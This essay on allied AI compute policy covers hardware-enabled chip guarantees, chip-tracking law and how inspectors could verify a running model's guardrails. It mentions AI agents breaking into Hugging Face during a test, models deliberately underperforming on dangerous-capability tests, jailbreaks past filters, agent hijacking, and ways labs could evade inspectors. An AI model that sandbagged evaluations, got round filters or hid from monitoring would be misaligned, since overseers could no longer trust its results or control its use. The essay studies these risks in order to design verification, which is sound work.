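Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on middle powers proposes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies give up chips in exchange for access to models. This is nearly the opposite of guaranteeing them a share of chips.

His deal avoids most of the problems with electricity and funding. A hospital in Lyon could use the newest American model without France supplying another gigawatt of electricity, and American companies would pay for the data centres. The deal also gives allies frontier models, which chips alone can't.

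The United States can end access in a day, as it did in June 2026, and keep every chip it has received. Davidson's kill switches are meant to deter this, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need allied supplies. The allies are in a better position if they keep the chips. After a breach, the hypothetical ally still has its 145 units, and its share of the world's compute halves over a year instead of falling to zero overnight. That would give it time to move its hospitals and banks to other, possibly worse, models.

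The two deals also suit different countries. Britain and Canada would depend on the chip-making allies to include them in a trade of supplies for access, but would depend less on their allies if they had their own chips, at least after delivery.

A large allied share would also weaken Davidson's case against middle powers building frontier models. With 18 per cent of the world's compute, the allies would be in the same range as Google, which has about a quarter. They would still lack Google's researchers and experience, and they would have to agree to use the chips for one project instead of dividing them among a dozen countries.

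Phillips-Robins and colleagues think allies could also use compute on their soil as leverage, as the OPEC countries do with oil. In their view, even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough if a bloc could credibly threaten to take it offline. But this works only if other countries depend on those chips. If the allies use them for their own hospitals and armies, switching them off hurts nobody else. Chips that serve the allies' own people make them more independent, but give them little of the leverage they would get from serving American customers.

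Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposes instead that the United States keep control of the most capable compute and supply its partners with "subfrontier" amounts. She would also give them useful applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier compute of their own. She would make an exception for Britain and Australia and bring them in as trusted frontier partners, because they could help the United States work around its domestic shortages. Under this plan, most other allies would get something close to the slower rows of the table.

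The allies would probably do best with a combined deal, in which they would take a smaller share than a fifth, own the chips, and have the labs install their newest models on them, much like the licensed copies in Belfield's partnership. An order from Washington would then stop only the updates. The US would be hard to persuade, because the labs would be putting their most valuable files in buildings that foreign governments control, and some of the best chips would leave the country for good. Before agreeing, both the labs and the US government would want a reliable way to know where each chip was and what it was running.

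## What safety rules can be built into chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its enclosure that report or restrict how people use the chip. If a lab installed its model's weights on the British government's chips, these mechanisms could help assure the lab that the chips were still in Britain and still running the model as agreed, and help assure Britain that the US government could not switch the chips off. Nvidia already sells chips with the simplest mechanisms, while the most ambitious exist only as designs.

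### What a chip can report

A manufacturer can give each chip an identity by storing a secret number, called a private key, in the chip. It records the matching public key in a register with the chip's owner and address. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that this chip produced the signature.

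Nvidia's recent data-centre chips hold such keys, but an international register is still a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, seven of which call for a register of chip locations. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI, working without a register, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese owners, smaller firms and unidentified owners.

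A signature shows which chip replied, but not where it is. To locate the chip, servers at known places send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip sold to Singapore were actually in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds, whereas a reply from within the city would take one or two. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares this method, ping-based location verification, to Apple's service for finding a lost phone.

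A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the chip can't look nearer unless another machine answers in its place, using the chip's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes protecting that key as the main security problem. The method gives only an approximate location. It can tell Singapore from Shanghai, but probably not from the Malaysian city just across the strait. This imprecision is partly an advantage, because an ally could show that its chips were in the country without revealing which building they were in.

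Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed statement about what software or model it is running. Nvidia offers a basic form in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips. The owner installs a small program that collects measurements of each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip signs the measurements, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The service repeats the check daily or whenever the owner asks. Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older generation that includes the H100.

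A pass confirms only that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware. To check the model too, the owner needs confidential computing, in which the processors keep the model and the user's data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. An attestation can then cover the software in that area. Intel offers a combined check of a server's main processor and its GPU, but it sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for verification. A British ministry checking a model on its own chips would therefore depend on a server that American authorities could presumably order shut off. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a state.

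### What a chip can refuse to do

An operating licence is a signed file that lets a chip run until a certain date. The chip checks the signature and the date, and stops or slows down once the licence expires. In some designs the file can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the licensing authority. Three of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such licences. They are still a proposal for AI chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

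Licences would take away an ally's main reason for owning chips, which is that the chips keep working after a dispute. If the chips needed a new American licence every 90 days, Washington could cut the ally's usable compute to zero within three months by not renewing the licences. An ally should accept licences only if it can sign them itself for chips on its own soil, or if several states share the power to sign.

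A limit on linking chips is less dangerous to the owner, because it allows ordinary use and prevents only large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. In a hypothetical example, groups training a model with a trillion weights must exchange a correction for every weight, which comes to two trillion bytes at two bytes each. A group answering users at 100,000 words a second sends out less than a million bytes a second. An outside connection of 10 million bytes a second could easily carry the answers, but a single training exchange would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of them.

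Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this limit with small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors can visit the site. The withdrawn US draft export rule of March 2026 included a similar limit for small buyers, enforced by software. These limits will become less effective if researchers find ways to train models with much less communication between groups of chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

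*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG that could apply all of these rules, and new ones as needed. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work.

In a flexHEG, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt, sign or block it. When thousands of devices train a model together, their guarantee processors exchange signed messages and combine their records. A lab could then prove that it had used less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing how much it had used.

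If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign statements. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, ruining it permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The rules are software, so the parties can change them. Each guarantee processor would have to install an update at set intervals, such as every three months, or it would block the AI chip. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could write the rules. If the nine founders of MacAskill's international project required six signatures on every update, the United States could not change the rules alone, whatever its share of the votes. The hardware would then enforce the founders' rule that is missing from his draft treaty.

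But four founders could stop every chip within three months by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending the current rules when the parties disagree. They also propose a baseline set of rules to serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. An ally should read the fallback more carefully than anything else in the agreement, because it determines whether hospitals can keep running the models they already have.

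The security parts would raise the price of each chip. Aarne and Petrie use an illustrative increase of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if two groups of states each supply their own set of parts. For allies buying a fifth of the world's AI computing equipment in 2026, that would add roughly $8 billion to $16 billion to their $160 billion bill.

Petrie and colleagues are confident some version of the device is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Nvidia's attestation is still much simpler than that version. Scher and Thiergart also warned that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research, and that physical inspection could often serve the same purpose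 in the meantime.

Petrie and colleagues expected development to be funded by customers who wanted to protect their models and by demand created by American export controls. The end of the Diffusion Rule, which included security requirements for foreign data centres, has weakened the demand from export controls.

### Which guardrails hardware can enforce

A flexHEG could let a lab put a model in another country without handing over a usable copy of the weights. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. In outline, it would work like this:

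1. The lab encrypts the weights so that only certain devices can decrypt them.
2. The guarantee processor checks that the model and its filters match the approved versions.
3. The device decrypts the weights inside the enclosure and runs the model there.
4. Users send encrypted questions and get encrypted answers, so neither the lab nor the data centre's owner can read them.

The check in the second step compares digital fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from files. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a different fingerprint. Fingerprints can show that nobody has altered an approved model, but somebody still has to decide which models to approve.

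| Rule | What the hardware checks | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved weights run | The fingerprint of the model file | Whether the approved model is safe |
| A required filter is present | The filter's fingerprint, and that answers pass through it | Whether the filter catches harmful answers |
| Training stays below a compute limit | The number of operations across all the devices | Whether a smaller training run produced a dangerous model |
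| The model stays below a set score on a test of dangerous abilities | That this model took the test and got the score | Whether the model did badly on purpose |

The first rule isn't enough, because a check on the weights alone couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The approved package would have to include the filters as well. Even then, the chips would not have detected the jailbreak that led to the June order. They would have correctly attested that the approved model was running behind the approved filter while Amazon's researchers got past it. Testers have to check whether a filter works. No chip can judge whether an answer is harmful, because the same explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer fix it or a criminal exploit it.

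Strict hardware rules could also delay repairs. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon report. If each new filter had needed six governments' signatures, the flaw might have gone unfixed for much longer. A better rule would let the lab add filters by itself but require the governments' consent to remove one. A guarantee processor could apply this rule, because it only has to confirm that the old filter is still there.

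### A chip that wary states could trust

An ally has little reason to rely on a guarantee processor that it suspects the Americans can secretly control. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which engineers in any country can study. But a published design can still contain a deliberate weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws in two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

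States with such suspicions could design the parts together, and their engineers would have to justify each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Mathematicians can often prove that software meets its specification, but they have no equally good way to verify a physical barrier.

If the states can't work together even on a design, two groups of them could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would handle everything that entered or left the AI chip, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each group could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. A country outside both groups could trust the device if it believed the two groups wouldn't collude.

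Duplicate processors prevent one side from secretly allowing something the agreement forbids. But either side could still stop the chips by making its own processor give wrong answers, which is most allies' main fear. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger if one group builds the guarantee processors for another group's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licensing function could let the builder restrict those chips. They would consider such a swap only for the enclosures.

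Even a good design depends on the factory building the chips as specified. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident inspectors from each group, separate laboratories for testing, and a detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a saboteur slips n bad devices into production and inspectors examine a fraction p of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If they examine one in 1,000, that chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 bad devices, about 10 per cent for 100, and 0.1 per cent for one.

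A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need many compromised devices, so sampling would probably expose it eventually. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, so Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to buyers at random to keep a saboteur from choosing where the compromised ones went.

### Balance of power and sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of guarantee that matter especially to middle powers. Balance of power guarantees address the fear that the leading state will use AI to build better AI and pull so far ahead that its rivals either submit or attack while they still can. Sovereignty guarantees would protect a state's independence even if another state had far better AI.

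Petrie and colleagues describe three ways hardware could support such promises. The leading state could use controlled deployment to install its model on another state's flexHEG devices, giving that state access that could not be revoked. It could prove that a new system lacked particular threatening abilities. The devices could also require several states to approve a large training run before it began.

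Irrevocable access comes closest to what the allies wanted in June 2026. A copy of Fable 5 on British devices would have kept working through the order, as would a licensed copy in Belfield's partnership. Anthropic would also have known that Britain couldn't copy the weights or remove the filters. But the access is irrevocable only if the devices can keep running the model without a new American signature, which depends on the fallback rules. The copy would also become outdated, so irrevocable access would do more for Britain's independence than for the balance of power.

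It is much harder to prove that a system lacks threatening abilities. Petrie and colleagues point out that nobody can list every worrying ability in advance, and that developers could train a model to do badly on the tests. Claims about weapons are harder still to prove, because a state could prove which software a drone's chip was running and then swap the chip when a war began.

Joint approval of training would protect the balance most directly, and it would give allies a veto, which MacAskill's treaty doesn't. It would also require the United States to put the devices in its own data centres and accept that foreign governments could stop its largest projects. An American government would probably consider that only if it got the same control over Chinese training runs.

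### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, could start with much simpler technology. Its main incentive is access to new chips. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI.

The agreement has four phases. In the first, members would give every advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a register. In the second, they would record each change of owner and audit chips at random. They would introduce on-chip hardware features only in the third phase. In the fourth, they would use the agreement to reinforce the agency's safeguards and monitoring. If the on-chip features worked poorly, members would still have the register and the audits.

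Belfield describes an auditing method, from earlier work by Shavit, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with a training run that its owner hasn't reported. Inspectors can later compare the results with the owner's usage reports. The method reveals very little about the owner's business and nothing about the content of the work.

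Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This helps with controlling new chips, but not those that unauthorized users already have. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as H100s and ran together at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, they would reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations in about nine weeks.

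In practice those chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes them harder to use in a single large training run but also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

The penalty for breaking the agreement, like any cut in chip supplies, would take effect slowly. It would also be hard to apply to the United States, because Taiwan would have to enforce an import ban against the country it most relies on for protection.

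### The Chip Security Act and the case against controls

American law may soon require location checks on chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final text, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century.

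The bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply under the draft: inspections, written declarations by companies, or pings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that pings are the cheapest, according to Infobae. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill wouldn't let anyone disable a chip.

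In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. He admits they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But the company's behaviour has since supported his account. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The service estimates a chip's location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

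Fleet Intelligence so far covers just over 100,000 GPUs, only about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

Nvidia also argues that built-in controls make chips less secure. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). China's cybersecurity agency has questioned the company about possible American backdoors, so even a rumour of one can cost Nvidia sales. Software experts replied that a location check needn't weaken a chip's security, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder. They are probably right, because a chip that signs a number and returns it gives outsiders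 no control over its work. Nvidia's argument is much stronger against operating licences. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could run chips without permission, and anyone who could block new licences could stop a country's data centres. The flexHEG design addresses part of this problem by making everything public, but its licensing system could still be attacked.

For allies, the bill's bigger flaw is that it would help the United States locate chips in their countries without helping them locate chips in the United States. It covers only chips that leave the United States, and Nvidia's new requirement covers only foreign neoclouds and supports audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The same technology would work equally well on chips in the United States. An allied agreement could put timing servers in every member country, open the register to all members and include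 American data centres, which hold most of the chips that the allies are worried about.

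## How foreign inspectors could check the guardrails of a running model

A lab that promises allies a model with guardrails could break that promise by running a different model from the one it declared, leaving the guardrails off, relying on guardrails that don't work, or exempting some users, such as agencies of its own government. Inspectors need different evidence to rule out each of these.

| What inspectors want to know | Evidence | Access they need |
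|---|---|---|
| Is this the declared model? | A signed fingerprint of the weights in use | Attestations from every server |
| Are the declared guardrails on? | Fingerprints of the filters, and a record of the settings | Attestations, settings and some source code |
| Do the guardrails work? | Results of attempts to get past them | Test accounts, time and, ideally, versions of the model with some guardrails removed |
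| Do they apply to every user? | Samples from all customers, and proof that no other copy is running | Every data centre that runs the model, including the government's |

Attestation can cover the model and its filters, but some guardrails are only settings that the lab chooses, such as which accounts may use which version of a model. An engineer may be able to exempt an account from a filter by editing one line of a database, so inspectors would need a signed record of the settings and every change to them.

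To learn whether a guardrail works, inspectors have to try to get past it and report how hard they tried, and their results may not hold under other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a group that studies how people could lose control of AI, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more when testers examine several AI agents working together instead of a single model. An honest finding would therefore be narrow, for example that five specialists spent 200 hours trying to get help with a certain kind of cyberattack and failed.

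To show that the guardrails apply to everyone, inspectors have to rule out an unguarded copy running somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult because inspectors must know about all use of a model before they can monitor it. They suggest securing the model's weights so that they can't leave a data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This would suit a joint project with a few sites better than today's companies, which also sell their models through several cloud providers.

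### One inspection, step by step

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors the right to check the guardrails of a running model. In a hypothetical case, British and Japanese inspectors have that right at an American lab that runs its model in a data centre in Texas.

The lab first files a declaration that gives the fingerprints of the weights, the filters and the software that runs them, and lists every data centre and every exempt group of users. The declaration also includes claims specific enough for inspectors to test, such as that the model won't write a working attack on unpatched software for an unverified user. A promise of "strong safeguards" alone is too vague to prove false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around testable claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify.

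The data centre then attests to what it runs, and inspectors compare the fingerprints with those in the declaration. They repeat the check at random times. The servers also keep a signed log of changes, so the lab can't run another model between checks and then put the declared one back.

Next, the inspectors send test requests through customer accounts opened under other names. If the lab knew which accounts were theirs, it could apply stricter filters to those accounts. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way until 2015, with software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected a test. The lab will probably ban some of the inspectors' accounts for suspicious behaviour, which is evidence that one of its guardrails works.

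Test requests show what a determined person could get out of the model. The inspectors also read a random sample of real sessions, in a secure room and with the users' names removed, to find out what customers actually get from it.

Suppose inspectors find a session in which the model wrote code to break into hospital software. The lab says the customer was a security company with permission to ask, but the inspectors find that the company isn't on the list of exempt users. The lab then claims the answer was a freak result, so both sides rerun the session on a sealed copy of the declared system. A model chooses its words partly at random, so they run it 100 times and count how often the filter lets the code through. Scher and Thiergart describe similar reruns, in a data centre all parties trust, for checking a lab's records of its training runs.

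A panel of three experts decides whether the lab broke the rule. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. The treaty sets any penalty separately. Anthropic and the White House had no such panel in June, when they disagreed about how serious the Amazon jailbreak was.

### How many sessions to read

The formula for finding sabotaged chips also works for sessions. If a share p of sessions break the rule and inspectors draw n sessions at random, the chance that they draw at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

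If 1 per cent of sessions break the rule, each session the inspectors draw has a 99 per cent chance of being clean. The chance of drawing 300 clean sessions in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors draw at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. This probability is almost the same whether the lab had a million sessions that day or a billion.

Inspectors need much larger samples to find rarer violations. If one session in 1,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including a violation, and inspectors need about 3,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the rate is one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. A service with 100 million sessions a day would still give 10,000 forbidden answers a day at that rate.

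Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half the violations they read, reviewing 300 sessions gives them a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one at the original violation rate of 1 per cent. If they wrongly flag one compliant session in 100, they will report about three violations in a sample of 300 that contains none.

AI could read far more sessions than people can, but its findings aren't yet dependable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports often lacked key details or were wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

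#### When the sample isn't random

The formula works only if every session has the same chance of selection. If the lab chose the sessions, it would choose clean ones. Inspectors can also bias the sample by accident, for example by taking all 300 sessions from a single day. If a filter fails completely on one day in 100, they have only a 1 per cent chance of picking that day, even though 1 per cent of all sessions break the rule.

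To prevent this, the lab could file a fingerprint of its complete list of sessions before the draw. This would commit the lab to the list without revealing it. The lab and the inspectors would then each hand over a number in a sealed envelope, and the two numbers together would determine which sessions to read. The lab couldn't predict the draw, and if it deleted an awkward session afterwards, the list would no longer match the fingerprint.

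Inspectors can't read transcripts of some sessions, because labs promise certain business customers that they won't keep them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log everything their chips do. For these customers, the log would record which model they used and how much text it processed, but not the text itself. An automatic checker could partly make up for the missing text by examining each answer inside the server's sealed area and keeping only a verdict.

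#### When some machines are undeclared

Even a perfectly random sample of declared sessions excludes sessions run on undeclared machines. If every violation happens on those machines, inspectors will find none, whether they read 300 sessions or 3 million, and the lab will look more trustworthy than it is.

Inspectors could look for chip-hours that the lab hasn't accounted for. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the lab has to explain how it used them. Dean and Larsen developed their log for a related purpose, verifying that companies have moved compute away from making AI more capable. They think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to evade it.

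An error of 6 per cent is tolerable for checking a slowdown but much too large for checking guardrails. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, it would leave 600 chips unaccounted for. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on 16 H100s, so those 600 chips could run 37 copies of it without any filters.

Searching for hidden machines is no easier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. They conclude that as fewer chips are needed, finding hidden ones is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions that a lab could also rent machines in a country outside the agreement. So inspectors would do better to watch how the weights move than to hunt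 for 16 chips.

Inspectors could also question the people who work there. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and an engineer who helped set up a secret copy would know about it. But employees need protection if they are to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

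### What outsiders can inspect today

| Who inspects | Basis | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Yes |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Only at the risk of a fine |
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic's public pledge and its agreements with METR | Yes, within the limits of those agreements |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Contracts with OpenAI | Yes, within the limits of those contracts |

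#### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has tested American models for several years, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

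In 2025 the institute tested whether people could get past OpenAI's guardrails against biological misuse, in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5 before its release. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the British researchers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies, and versions of the models with some protections removed. They could also read the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The two teams met weekly, and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with changes ranging from engineering fixes to retraining.

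An ordinary customer could not have done most of this. Someone who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Testers who can remove one layer can find out how much the others stop on their own. However, a dozen reports show only that the guardrails had holes, not how many remained after the repairs.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers need time. Its specialists found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, so inspectors on a short visit would probably have passed the product. After further work, the specialists combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and in about half of their attempts they could take over the computer systems the agent was using. TMCnet reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

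Tests like these show whether guardrails work, but not what a lab runs the following week or which filters its government customers get. In September 2026 Washington asked the labs to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, so Britain can't count on being able to run even these tests.

#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, that cover general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The makers of these models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the models, including by deliberately attacking them.

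The Commission can demand documents from these companies. If they aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including source code. It can then order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

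These powers could give inspectors much of the evidence they need about the model sold in Europe, but they have three gaps. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models give access to the model but don't mention surprise visits to data centres. Its code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. And the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission can't use it to check the copy that an American intelligence agency runs.

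The legal right could also conflict with American law. The June directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5. If the Commission had demanded access for its experts that month, Anthropic would have had to break the order to comply. The EU could have fined the company or shut it out of the European market, which had just lost access to the model.

Allies outside the EU don't share these powers. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so Britain or Japan couldn't expect it to pass on what it learned about a model's defences.

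#### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to the company. They could then check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, the largest American AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

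Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike those supervisors, who work for the state and have legal powers, evaluators are at a lab by invitation.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October it announced it had started giving this access to a team from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

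METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Because it can't sample customers' sessions, it can't directly observe how often the guardrails fail in real use or whether some customers are exempt from them. It can still examine how the company builds and tests its guardrails.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. More than 100 AI researchers asked in a September letter that evaluators have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, because it already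 runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although critics object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire what it describes as deep access. This may include source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics said the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. None of the groups gets the company's internal messages, and Apollo must inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI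 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The publishing terms matter just as much. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An inspector for an allied government should insist on at least the right to disclose refusals, because readers can learn a good deal from what a lab refused to confirm.

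OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they will probably reveal little about the guardrails that foreign customers rely on. Neither company's arrangements give allied governments a right to send their own people. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that American law require embedded evaluators. That would make the promise legally binding, but allies would still depend on Washington to share the results.

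### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than six decades. It mainly counts nuclear material, using a unit called the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Plant operators keep accounts, governments report them to the agency, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they weigh and measure. Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that haven't been in a reactor, the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a month.

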